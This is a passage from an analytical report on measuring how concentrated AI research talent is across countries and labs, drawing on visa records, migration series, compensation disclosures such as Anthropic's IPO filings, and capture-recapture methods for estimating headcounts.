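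## Using immigration data to measure concentration by country

Career profiles are least reliable for tracking moves between countries, because their coverage varies widely by country. Governments keep better records of the people they admit. But none of the main visa categories is based on AI skill, so an analyst has to filter the records by employer or job title and account for people who didn't need a visa.

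### H-1B petitions

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates in specialised jobs. An employer first asks the Department of Labor to certify the job, then petitions the immigration agency, USCIS, on behalf of a particular worker. Each stage produces its own public records. The Labor Department's files give the occupation but not the outcome of the petition. The USCIS files give decisions by employer, place and industry back to 2009, according to Binghamton University's *H-1B Employer Data Hub*. They contain no details of individual cases, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS Launches H-1B Data Hub* notes, so nobody can use them alone to tell researchers from other workers.

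Certified jobs greatly outnumber new visa holders. WBAP's *New DOL Data* (2026) reports 830,710 certified positions in the data released for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, nearly ten times the annual limit of 85,000 new visas for companies. Many certifications are for renewals or changes of job, and some never lead to a visa.

Approvals are closer to what an analyst wants, but they count decisions, not people. USCIS classes an approval as "initial" if it is for new employment or a second, concurrent job, and as "continuing" otherwise. The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) found 114,806 initial approvals and 291,542 continuing ones. The continuing approvals included 68,167 for people changing employer, a group that would include a researcher who left Google for OpenAI on an H-1B. Counting only initial approvals as hires would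 miss 37% of the H-1B workers who joined a new employer that year. Adding the two groups together would overcount hires, because one person can have several continuing approvals in a year and many continuing approvals are for people who stayed with the same employer. Tilo's *Two-thirds of Microsoft's H-1B approvals went to existing staff* (2026) reports one example.

The limit also hides changes in demand. About 442,000 people entered the lottery for fiscal year 2025, far more than could get a visa. Lottery rules introduced in 2026 favour the highest-paid workers, and Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) reports that the pool of applicants shrank sharply. Yet the government still received enough petitions to fill the limit by July, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2026). The number of new company visas can therefore stay about the same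 while the number of people trying to come falls steeply. A lab that pays well may also gain approvals under the new rules without recruiting any harder.

### Visas for exceptional ability, and green cards

The O-1A is a temporary visa for extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics, and has no annual limit. Applicants without a major international prize have to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as influential work, high pay or experience judging others' work. The EB-1A applies a similar test but leads to a green card (permanent residence). People can apply for it without an employer, so filtering by employer may miss those who do.

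Both categories admit biologists, company founders and sports coaches as well as AI researchers. A rise in approvals may also just reflect people switching from the H-1B. *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that interest in the O-1 is growing as the H-1B becomes less certain, and that lawyers are warning about services that promise to build an applicant's profile.

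H-1B records overstate the Indian-born share of a lab's foreign staff, and the bias grows over time. Annual limits on green cards, including one for each country of birth, can keep an Indian-born researcher on repeated H-1B renewals for a decade or more. A British-born colleague hired on the same day may get a green card within a few years and disappear from the records.

Citizens never appear in these records, and immigrants stop appearing once they get a green card. Recent graduates are often missing too, because someone with an American science or technology degree can usually work for up to three years on a student visa.

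### Britain, the European Union and China

Visa counts are hard to compare between countries because each country requires visas from different groups of people. Before 2021, EU citizens could join Google DeepMind in London without a visa, so some of the later rise in British work visas came from the rule change. Britain's Skilled Worker visa requires a sponsoring employer, but its Global Talent visa does not. The government publishes a register of licensed sponsors, but it doesn't show how many people each one employs.

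The EU's Blue Card is for graduates with a job offer above a salary threshold. A French researcher who joins a German lab doesn't need one and so won't appear in Blue Card figures, but an Indian researcher who joins the same lab probably will.

China has an R visa for senior foreign specialists and, since October 2025, a K visa for young science and technology graduates. Neither covers Chinese citizens returning from abroad, who are probably the largest group of AI researchers moving to China. Even a complete count of Chinese visas would therefore probably miss most of the migration that matters for a comparison with the United States.

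### What petitions show about companies

Petitions name the employer, so they can also show how foreign recruits are divided among companies. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) gives figures for five large technology companies. Each total in the first column is the company's number of software developers divided by software developers' share of that total. Apple's figure of five research scientists is the total for all five companies minus the figures for the other four.

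| Company | Certified applications for new jobs, October 2024 to June 2025 | Of which research scientists | Initial approvals, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 4,730 | 325 | 4,644 |
| Google | About 4,040 | 179 | 1,050 |
| Meta | About 1,790 | 295 | 1,555 |
| Apple | About 1,660 | 5 | 823 |
| Microsoft | About 1,240 | 10 | 1,394 |

Google has 30% of the five companies' applications but only 11% of their approvals. The foundation doesn't explain the gap, but it warns that not every certification leads to an approved petition. Estimating hires from certified applications rather than approvals would nearly triple Google's share.

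The HHI also depends on which occupations are counted. It is 0.25 for all the applications and 0.34 for research scientists alone, where Amazon and Meta together have 76%. But Microsoft surely recruited more than ten researchers from abroad. It filed 167 applications for data scientists, and some of those people may do work that Meta would call research. The foundation uses a much looser filter. It reports that more than 80% of the applications were for occupations connected to AI, and it seems to count market research analysts among them, because nearly all of the ten occupations in its table are needed to reach that share. CSET's definition of AI development jobs, which requires a direct contribution to building AI systems, would be a better starting point for an analyst who can see job titles.

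OpenAI and Anthropic are too small to appear among the 25 employers with the most initial approvals, but they appear in the Labor Department's files. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) cites a Business Insider count of certified applications for January to March, the second quarter of the fiscal year. Between 2025 and 2026, the count rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, while it fell at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's share of the two companies' applications rose from 33% to 48%, close to its 47% share of their combined staff in March 2026. With counts this small, the match could easily be a coincidence.

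Employer names need the same cleaning as in profile data. The foundation lists ByteDance (449 initial approvals) and TikTok (412) separately, but together they would rank fifth in the country. Addresses can also mislead. Arlington, Virginia, had 4,836 initial approvals and San Francisco had 2,222, probably because Amazon files from its second headquarters in Arlington. Bickerton (2026), in *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer*, similarly notes that Infosys recruits do not necessarily work in the Texas city where the company files. Infosys's new approvals went from 2,489 to 257 to 2,088 in three years, so a single year can be a very poor guide to an employer's size.

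Even clean petition data can exaggerate concentration if some labs recruit more people who need visas. Suppose two labs each hire 200 researchers. One recruits heavily from universities, and 80 of its hires need a petition. The other recruits mostly from rival labs, where more people already have green cards, and only 20 of its hires need one. The first lab has 80% of the petitions, which gives an HHI of 0.68, but it made only 50% of the hires, and the correct HHI is 0.5.

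### Stay rates

A stay rate is the share of a group who are still in the country after a set time. For researchers who came as students:

stay rate after five years = graduates still in the country five years later / all graduates in the group

Intentions to stay are the easiest data to collect. The US government's Survey of Earned Doctorates asks people finishing a doctorate whether they plan to stay, but plans change, and visas and job offers can fall through. Checking where people live years later is more reliable, though some can't be traced. In a hypothetical group of 200 foreign graduates, 160 intend to stay. Five years later, an analyst finds 130 of the 200 in the country and 40 abroad, and can't trace the other 30. The intended stay rate is 80%. The measured rate is 76% if the analyst excludes the untraced people, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 65% to 80%, depending on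 how many of them are in the country.

H-1B records alone would give a much lower stay rate. If 70 of the 130 who stayed had obtained green cards, at most 60 would still have a work visa, and the apparent stay rate would be at most 30%.

The stay rate also depends on the choice of starting group. In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of Chinese-educated researchers, the six-year stay rate was 87%, equivalent to losing about 2.3% a year. But these researchers had already published at a top conference and were already at American institutions, so the rate for all foreign students who finished a doctorate in 2019 could be quite different.

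Stay rates have a large effect because foreign students make up 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. If 100 such students graduate, all 20 Americans stay and 75% of the others do too, the country keeps 80 people. At a stay rate of 65% it keeps 72, a tenth fewer. (The stay rates are invented.)

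A drop in student arrivals will also reduce the supply, but later. *Beyond Ethics* (2025), a paper on medical AI, cites a 19% fall in international student arrivals in August 2025, including a 44% fall from India. Because a doctorate takes around five years, most of the effect on new doctoral graduates would not appear until about 2030.

### Net inflow and the total

Net inflow is arrivals minus departures. Next year's total also depends on how many people enter the field at home and how many leave it:

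next year's total = this year's total + arrivals − departures + new researchers trained at home − people leaving the field

Suppose a country has 10,000 of the world's 30,000 researchers. Each year 1,000 arrive and 400 leave, and the last two terms in the equation cancel out. Then arrivals fall by 80%, to 200 a year, while departures stay the same.

| All figures invented | If arrivals stay at 1,000 | If arrivals fall to 200 |
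|---|---|---|
| Net inflow each year | +600 | −200 |
| Researchers after one year | 10,600 | 9,800 |
| Researchers after five years | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of the world total after five years | 43% | 30% |

After a year, the country has lost only 2% of its researchers, because one year's arrivals are few compared with everyone who came before. A loss that small is easy to overlook in the total, but after five years the country has 31% fewer researchers than it would have had.

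### The reported 89% fall

The AI Index 2026 reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures have been widely repeated, sometimes inaccurately. The Next Web (2026) reported that 80% of the decline since 2017 happened in the last year, but the correct share is about half. If the 2017 number was 100, the latest is 11 and the number a year earlier was 55, so the last year accounts for 44 of the 89 points lost.

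The underlying data come from Zeki. According to the Stanford HAI appendix, they cover 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. These people work in companies and universities, and few of them can be frontier researchers in the sense used here. Zeki uses each person's career history to assign them to a country for each year.

The 89% may not refer to arrivals. The web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), puts the claim about people "moving to the United States" next to a chart of *net* flows. In that chart, the US figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the headline uses the same series, the figure would have been about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024.

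Net inflow can fall much faster than arrivals. In a hypothetical case where arrivals fall from 500 to 250 and departures from 264 to 224, net inflow drops by 89%, from 236 to 26, although arrivals only halve. The real flows may have followed a similar pattern, since Stanford HAI reports that movement in both directions is declining.

Late profile updates probably exaggerate the last year's fall in net inflow. Zeki uses a researcher's last known country until their profile changes, so someone who moved to California in 2025 may still count as living in Toronto. Zeki also averages the flows over 12 months, which smooths the series but doesn't add the moves missing from profiles. If the 2025 figure missed 30% of moves in both directions and the 2024 figure were complete, the true net inflow would be 37 instead of 26, and the fall would be 71% instead of 80%.

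People enter the dataset only after they have produced something. A student who moved to the United States in 2017 and published a first AI paper in 2021 can now count as a 2017 arrival, but one who moved in 2025 and won't publish until 2028 can't count yet. If Zeki builds its earlier figures from today's list of people, as its description suggests, its count of recent arrivals will always be too low. Saving each year's dataset and comparing figures compiled the same number of years after arrival would fix this.

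Excluding China could bias the result the other way, because a researcher who leaves an American lab for Beijing may drop out of the data instead of counting as a departure.

Other series show a smaller change or none:

| Source | People covered | Finding for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeki, in the AI Index | 658,000 people with AI output, outside China | American net inflow of 26.0, down from 324.6 in 2022 |
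| Zeki's 2025 report | About 800,000 people, outside China | American net inflow of about zero |
| LinkedIn, in the AI Index | Members with AI skills | American net inflow of 1.22 per 10,000 members |
| BCG | Graduates with at least one AI skill | Cross-border moves down 12% worldwide |

The second row comes from Tech.co, which reported that the decline began in late 2022. The same company supplied both sets of figures, so this row is not independent confirmation.

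The Stanford HAI chapter on the economy shows Canada, Germany and Australia gaining AI workers on LinkedIn's measure, while all three were losing them on Zeki's. The chapter's LinkedIn figures are also inconsistent, with the United States at 1.22 in one chart and 0.92 in another.

BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) covers about 315,000 AI workers who changed country in 2025. BCG counts anyone with a degree and one skill from a list that includes data science and Hadoop, a tool for processing large datasets. BCG (2026) also reports in its press release that the United States lost some of its share of AI talent, so arrivals there probably fell by somewhat more than 12%, which is still far less than 80%. Both figures could be right if arrivals of published researchers have fallen much faster than arrivals of ordinary data scientists, but the problems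 with Zeki's recent data could explain part of the gap. The evidence that net inflow has fallen since 2022 is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

The fall in net flows has so far made little difference to concentration among countries. Zeki counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, or 34% of the 658,000 people it identified. The American share is 42% among the 21 countries listed, whose figures add up to about 523,000. The HHI for these countries is 0.21, equivalent to 4.8 countries of equal size. If the net flows are monthly, as the 12-month average suggests, a year at the 2022 peak would raise the American share by about 0.7 percentage points, and a year at the 2025 level would raise it by 0.06.

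At that rate, the number of researchers each country trains could easily matter more than the number who move. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produces more graduates with AI-relevant doctorates than the United States, and that the number is growing faster in China. Graduates who stay in China are missing from Zeki's data, so the American share of the world's AI researchers must be lower than either 34% or 42%.

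## What pay data show and what they do not

The Labor Department files that list certified H-1B jobs also give the wage each employer promised, so they are a natural place to start. But they cover only base pay, and shares may make up the larger part of an employee's pay at a frontier lab.

### What each source captures

| Source | Part of pay it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visa filings | The promised base wage | Shares, most bonuses, and everyone who needs no visa |
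| Job adverts | A range of base salaries for the role | Shares, and where in the range a recruit ends up |
| Self-reported pay sites | Salary, bonus and shares, as the user describes them | People who don't report, and later changes in share value |
| Leaked offers | A headline total, often covering several years | Conditions, and whether anyone accepted |
| Company accounts | The employer's full cost, with shares at their value when granted | Differences between people, and gains since the grant |

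In a visa filing, the employer has to promise to pay at least the going rate for the occupation in that area, or what it pays similar staff if that is higher. Share grants don't count towards this minimum. Because the 2026 lottery rules favour well-paid jobs, a lab can improve a recruit's odds by moving some pay from shares into salary. Wages in the filings would then rise even if total pay stayed the same.

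California and New York require most employers to include a salary range in job adverts. The range can be very wide when one title covers both new graduates and veterans. If an advert offers $300,000 to $700,000 and most recruits get about $350,000 (invented figures), an analyst who uses the midpoint will overestimate typical pay by about 43%.

Sites such as Levels.fyi and Glassdoor collect pay details from employees, usually anonymously. Levels.fyi asks about shares as well as salary, which makes it more useful than job adverts for studying labs. However, the people who report may be unusually well paid or especially curious about whether they are underpaid. A small lab may also have so few entries that one false report distorts its average.

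Company accounts are more reliable, but they usually give one pay total for the whole workforce. The £2.3 million average that Ingham took from the accounts of OpenAI's UK arm covers only 110 people. Their mix of jobs may differ greatly from the parent company's, so the figure is a poor guide to OpenAI's pay elsewhere.

### Anthropic's pay bill

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus included accounts only up to June. An amendment on 2 November added unaudited interim accounts for the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The Chinese technology site DoNews, relaying a *Business Insider* report on the amendment, says that Anthropic had 5,300 staff and that share-based pay made up $1.1 billion of its $1.7 billion in staff costs for the quarter.

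| July to September 2026 | Total | Per employee | Per employee, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay | $1.1 billion | $208,000 | $830,000 |
| Salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.6 billion | $113,000 | $453,000 |
| All personnel costs | $1.7 billion | $321,000 | $1.28 million |

Shares therefore make up about 65% of the cost. A source that records only base pay would miss somewhat more than that, because the second row also includes bonuses, benefits and taxes.

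The $1.1 billion figure for share-based pay is second-hand, but it fits another figure from the filing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Adding $1.1 billion and $2 billion back to the operating loss of $567 million gives a profit of $2.53 billion, or 15% of the quarter's $17 billion revenue.

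The donation charge is larger than the pay bill, so including it would more than double the cost per employee, to a yearly rate of $2.8 million. Matched donations don't make staff richer, so they are not pay in the ordinary sense, but they could help attract someone who plans to give away a lot of money.

The average also depends on which staff count is used. The 5,300 figure is the total on 30 September, after a quarter of rapid hiring. Averaging it with Revelio Labs' June estimate of 4,747 gives about 5,000 people, which raises the yearly cost per person to $1.35 million.

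Personnel costs for the first nine months were $4.8 billion, so the first half cost $3.1 billion even though the company was smaller then. Based on Revelio's estimates for those months, the yearly cost per person was roughly $1.56 million, higher than in the third quarter. The first half may have included one-off share costs, or the newest recruits may have cost less. Either way, multiplying one quarter's costs by four gives only a rough estimate of annual personnel costs.

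### What the average hides

The $1.28 million average covers salespeople, accountants and recruiters as well as researchers. If a fifth of the staff were researchers who cost twice as much as everyone else, each researcher would cost about $2.1 million a year. If they cost five times as much, each would cost about $3.6 million. The filing is consistent with both figures, so a company-wide average is a poor guide to what a frontier researcher earns.

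Estimates of what staff own give some idea of how wealth is spread among them. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts employees' combined holdings at $232 billion when the shares went on sale at $83 in November, an average of about $44 million each. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that 598 employees, not counting the founders, had at least $100 million. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

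If 2,800 people had more than $10 million, the other 2,500 had at most $25 billion between them, or 11% of the total. The median employee had about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These figures come from a model rather than from ownership records. The $232 billion may include shares that belong to former employees, in which case the $44 million average is too high for current employees.

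Much of this spread probably reflects when people joined rather than how good they are. Suppose one employee received $1 million of shares when the price was $3, and another received $1 million at $60. At $83, the first grant is worth $27.7 million and the second $1.4 million. An early recruiter could easily have more wealth than a brilliant researcher who arrived in 2026, so ranking people by wealth would be a bad way to find the best researchers.

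### Shares when granted and shares now

American accounting rules normally fix the cost of a share grant on the day the company makes it, then spread that cost over the time the employee has to stay to earn it. A later rise in the share price makes the employee richer without changing the recorded cost. The $1.1 billion for the third quarter therefore consists of portions of the cost of grants made over several years, many of them at far lower share prices.

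The value a filing gives for equity pay can be far below what the equity could turn out to be worth. Anthropic's filing values the shares and options that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in 2025 at about $13 million. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that they would be worth about $330 million, or 25 times as much, if the company were worth $2 trillion.

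Employees as a group held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares for $2.91 on average, and 1.1 billion units of other share-based pay. If each of those units is worth one share, the total value at a share price of P dollars is:

value in billions of dollars = 1.8 × (P − 2.91) + 1.1 × P

| Price in November 2026 | Share price | Value of staff holdings | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
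| Bottom of the expected range, 17 November | $70 | $198 billion | $37 million |
| Offer price | $83 | $235 billion | $44 million |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $277 billion | $52 million |
| Reported on 23 November | About $88 | $250 billion | $47 million |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the expected range. Within a week, the estimate per employee varied by $15 million, although the staff and their work were the same. The share price is a safer basis for this calculation than the company's reported value. Fore gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, while Cameron gives $1.27 trillion at $97.17, presumably because they count different sets of shares.

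The next accounts could also be misleading. The founders' restricted stock units, which turn into shares in instalments, pay out only once the company is listed. Under accounting rules, a company doesn't record the cost of such units until that condition is met. If ordinary staff hold the same kind of units, the accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will include a large charge for earlier work, and the cost per employee will appear to jump.

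Which value to use depends on the question. The value at grant is closer to what a lab chose to pay for someone. The current value of shares that an employee has not yet earned is closer to what a rival would have to offer to hire them away. A researcher might hold unearned shares that were worth $1 million at grant and are now worth $20 million (again, invented figures). A rival's $20 million offer would look extravagant in a headline, but it would only replace what the researcher would lose by leaving.

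### The nine-figure offers of 2025

The best-known pay figures in the field come from Meta's recruitment drive in the summer of 2025. In June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Altman was not a neutral source, because Meta was recruiting from his company. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, publicly denied that the three had received $100 million signing bonuses.

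Later reports named individuals. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million over the same period. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years if bonuses and share growth were exceptional. Tulloch declined, and Meta disputed the description of the offer. He joined Meta that October, but the terms are not public, so the $1.5 billion should not be recorded as his pay.

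Deitke's package is one of the few that the press reported as both offered and accepted. It works out at $62.5 million a year, but that figure is based on press reports, not a published contract. Sequoia Capital's essay also describes packages worth hundreds of millions, but it names no recipients, so it adds little evidence.

A package's total can also differ greatly from what the person receives. According to Kabir, Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year, in September 2026. Assuming the package paid out evenly over six years, the researcher would have given up five-sixths of it by leaving then.

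Nine-figure packages for a few people are credible, then, but we can infer almost nothing from them about ordinary researchers' pay. If a lab had 1,000 staff earning $1 million each, putting ten of them on Deitke's terms would raise average pay to $1.6 million without changing what the other 990 earn.

### Why high pay does not prove concentration

In theory, having few employers should push pay down, but a few employers who badly want the same people can also bid it up. Suppose that a researcher is worth $10 million a year to lab A, $8 million to lab B and $500,000 to anyone else. If A and B compete, A has to pay slightly more than $8 million to keep the researcher. If they agree not to recruit from each other, A has to pay only slightly more than $500,000. The labs have the same staff in both cases, so every concentration index is the same, yet pay differs by a factor of about 16.

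Even at $8 million, the researcher earns $2 million less than the work is worth to A. A third lab that valued the researcher at $9.5 million would raise pay again, but ten more labs that valued the researcher at $1 million would not change it. Pay depends on how much the second-highest bidder would offer, which can't be determined by counting employers.

Well-paid workers can still be underpaid, as they were in Silicon Valley. In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel and several other companies had agreements not to recruit one another's employees until the Justice Department intervened. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) uses salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor to compare these companies with others before and after the investigation, and estimates that the agreements cut salaries by 5.6%. The salaries were still high by ordinary standards, so their level alone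 would not have revealed the agreements.

Comparing pay with revenue doesn't show how much power employers have either. Anthropic's personnel costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 10% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But most of the money went on computing, and the company made an operating loss, so the low share doesn't show that it kept most of what its staff produced. To measure employer power, an analyst would need to know how much revenue Anthropic would lose if one researcher left, and no public accounts contain that figure.

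### Superstars

Rivalry explains why labs bid, but not why anyone would be worth $60 million a year when a slightly less able colleague earns a small fraction of that. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives two conditions for such gaps. Customers must not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and serving a larger audience must require little extra effort from the performer. A singer can sell a recording to millions, so the best singer takes much of the market even if the second best is nearly as good.

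Frontier research can meet both conditions. A better way to train a model takes roughly the same effort to invent whether the lab then uses it on ten chips or a million, and several minor improvements may not add up to one good one. If an improvement saves a given percentage of computing costs:

value of the improvement = percentage saved × computing budget

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs is close to $10 billion a quarter. At that scale, a researcher whose idea saves 1.1% is worth $110 million a quarter, and one whose idea saves 1% is worth $100 million. If the lab can use only one of the two ideas, it should be willing to pay up to $10 million more a quarter for the first researcher. At a lab that spends $100 million a quarter, the same difference in skill is worth only $100,000. (The savings are invented.)

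Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) estimate this effect for chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* In their model, replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%. Yet the best earns over 500% more than the 250th, because the largest companies are so big that even a tiny improvement is worth a great deal.

The same reasoning implies that the best researchers will gather at the labs with the most computing power, because those labs can afford to pay the most for a small advantage. Pay and concentration could then rise together without either causing the other.

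The argument is weaker when a lab can't tell in advance who will have the better idea. A researcher's past results may owe a lot to luck or to a strong team, and the lab that wins a bidding contest may be the one that overestimated the researcher most. Rivals may copy an idea within months, which shortens the time a lab can profit from it. Very large offers show what a lab expected from a researcher, and that expectation can be wrong.

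### Which patterns would support which reading

Changes in pay are more informative than its level, particularly when an analyst can compare people who do similar work.

| Pattern | Reading it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises for the same jobs when a new lab opens nearby | Employers had been holding pay down | A rise in demand that also prompted the new lab to open |
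| People with outside offers get large raises and similar colleagues don't | Employers have power over staff who don't look elsewhere | Rivals can see differences in skill that the data miss |
| Pay jumps for a small group when one rival starts recruiting, and falls back when it stops | Rivalry between a few bidders | A rise and fall in share prices |
| Pay rises at labs, banks and universities alike | A general shortage of the skill | Higher pay across the whole economy |
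| The gap between the best and the next best widens as computing budgets grow, with the number of labs unchanged | Superstar effects | Rich labs sharing their good fortune with senior staff |
| Holdings differ mainly by joining date | Luck with the share price | Early recruits were more senior |

In the Census records described earlier, top pay rose much faster in industry than in universities. This fits either rivalry or superstar effects and doesn't point to a general shortage. The 2025 offers look most like rivalry over a small group, since one company's recruitment drive set them off. Neither the records nor the offers are a clean test, because computing budgets and technology companies' share prices were rising at the same time.

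A better test would compare labs' share grants to new recruits just before and just after a rival entered the market, with shares valued on the day of each grant. Visa filings and job adverts can't provide these figures because they leave out shares, and company accounts mix new grants with old ones. Pay sites that record the date and share component of each offer come closest, if enough recruits at each lab have reported.

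## Combining the sources into one estimate with an error range

Every source described so far misses some researchers, but not always the same ones. LinkedIn may include engineers who never publish, and model reports may name scientists who have no LinkedIn profile. An analyst can compare the lists of names to estimate how many people are missing from all of them. Visa files and company accounts don't name ordinary staff, so they can't be used as lists, but the analyst can still use them to rule out some estimates.

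The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the jobs, employers and date that the count will cover.
2. For each lab, compile at least two lists of names from separate sources.
3. Work out which entries on different lists refer to the same person.
4. Estimate how many people are missing from every list.
5. Turn the labs' totals into shares and calculate the HHI.
6. Recalculate the HHI with low and high counts for each lab, then repeat everything with a second definition of researcher.

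The first step, defining who counts, can affect the estimate more than all the others. CSET estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. Its older definition, based on occupation alone, gives nearly 28 million, or 54 times as many.

### Estimating who is on neither list

The fourth step uses the same method as the earlier estimate from two lists of press-reported moves. It is called capture-recapture, and biologists developed it for counting animals. They mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Lists of names work the same way. Suppose model reports name 1,200 of a lab's researchers, career profiles identify 1,500, and 900 people are on both lists. (All the numbers for this lab are invented.) The profiles include 75% of the people in the reports. If they also include 75% of the lab's researchers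 as a whole, the total is 2,000:

total = first list × second list / people on both = 1,200 × 1,500 / 900 = 2,000

The lists contain 1,800 different people, so about 200 are on neither.

Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, gives an approximate formula for the error due to chance. With p₁ and p₂ as the shares of the total on each list, here 60% and 75%:

variance = total × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (p₁p₂) = 444

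The standard error is the square root of this, about 21, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1,960 to 2,040. This interval holds only under five assumptions that Račinskij sets out. The population must stay the same between the two lists. Being on one list must not change a person's chance of being on the other. On at least one list, everyone must have the same chance of appearing. The lists must contain no duplicates or people outside the population, and the matching between them must be perfect.

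### When people on one list are likelier to be on the other

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. As with the press lists, both sources may miss the same obscure people. A data company may also look up the profiles of people it finds in model reports, so being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where the doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers.

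Suppose the lab actually has 2,400 researchers. Of the 1,200 named in the reports, 900 have profiles, but only 600 of the other 1,200 do. The odds of having a profile are 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is 3. An analyst would see the same lists as before and again estimate 2,000, which is 400 too few.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how to work out a range instead. For two lists, the calculation is:

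total = people seen + odds ratio × (only on first × only on second / on both)

= 1,800 + odds ratio × (300 × 600 / 900) = 1,800 + 200 × odds ratio

An odds ratio below 1 would make the standard estimate too high. This could happen if people credited in model reports feel less need for a LinkedIn profile.

You can't determine the odds ratio from two lists alone, but you can use a staff total to limit it. If the lab has 4,000 employees and at least 1,600 work in sales, finance and other non-research jobs, it has at most 2,400 researchers, and the odds ratio is at most 3. The range for the number of researchers is then 1,800 to 2,400, far wider than the 95% interval.

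Sun and colleagues tested their approach on three lists that together named 306 people who inject drugs in Brussels. Standard models estimated totals from 272 to 880, depending on the lists and assumptions used. The lowest estimate used only two of the lists and was smaller than the number of people already found.

*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) covers the same problem in estimates of modern slavery. Binette and Steorts prove that if some people are more visible than others on both lists, a large two-list estimate will be too low. In one of their examples, only 20% of people are on any list and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total. A third list, such as conference authors, can reduce the error considerably, but the estimate may then be too high or too low. A fourth, fifth or sixth list made little difference in their model.

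Splitting the lab into groups can make the estimate more accurate. Suppose 1,000 researchers often speak in public and each has an 80% chance of being on each list, while 1,000 others each have a 20% chance. Each list will have about 1,000 names, with about 680 on both, which gives an estimate of 1,471 researchers instead of the true 2,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct 1,000 for each, but this requires both lists to include information that tells the groups apart.

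With three or more lists, the analyst can also test the method on a group of known size. Binette and Steorts took 94 people on one British list, 40 of whom were also on other lists, and used those other lists to estimate the size of the group. In a series of such tests, all four methods they tried underestimated the true number on average, and their 95% intervals contained it only 60% to 90% of the time. An analyst could run the same test on a lab's conference authors.

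### Matching, dates and ineligible names

Missed matches make the estimate too high, because one person looks like two, and false matches make it too low. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in Yemen, warns that common names could have caused such mistakes. Chinese names are a particular risk when counting AI researchers, because different names can look identical in the Latin alphabet.

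Račinskij's remedy is to recheck a sample carefully. If an analyst rechecks 200 of the 1,200 names from the model reports and finds eight missed matches and two false matches, the sample's overlap is six people too small, which scales to 36 for the whole list. Correcting the overlap from 900 to 936 lowers the estimate from 2,000 to 1,923.

Staff turnover can cause a larger error. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, notes that children coming and going during a two-day count would have inflated its estimates. Two lists of lab staff may date from most of a year apart. Suppose the model report dates from January and the profiles from December. In between, 200 of the 2,000 researchers leave and 1,000 join. With the same coverage as before, the estimate is about 3,100, although the lab had 2,000 researchers in January and 2,800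 in December. Profiles include job dates, so the analyst can avoid this error by using only the profiles of people who were at the lab in January.

Ineligible names also distort the estimate by more than their number. If 300 of the people found only through profiles turn out to be product engineers, removing them lowers the estimate by 400, to 1,600.

Small labs have too little overlap for a precise answer. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula that also works when there are no matches:

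total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (people on both + 1) − 1

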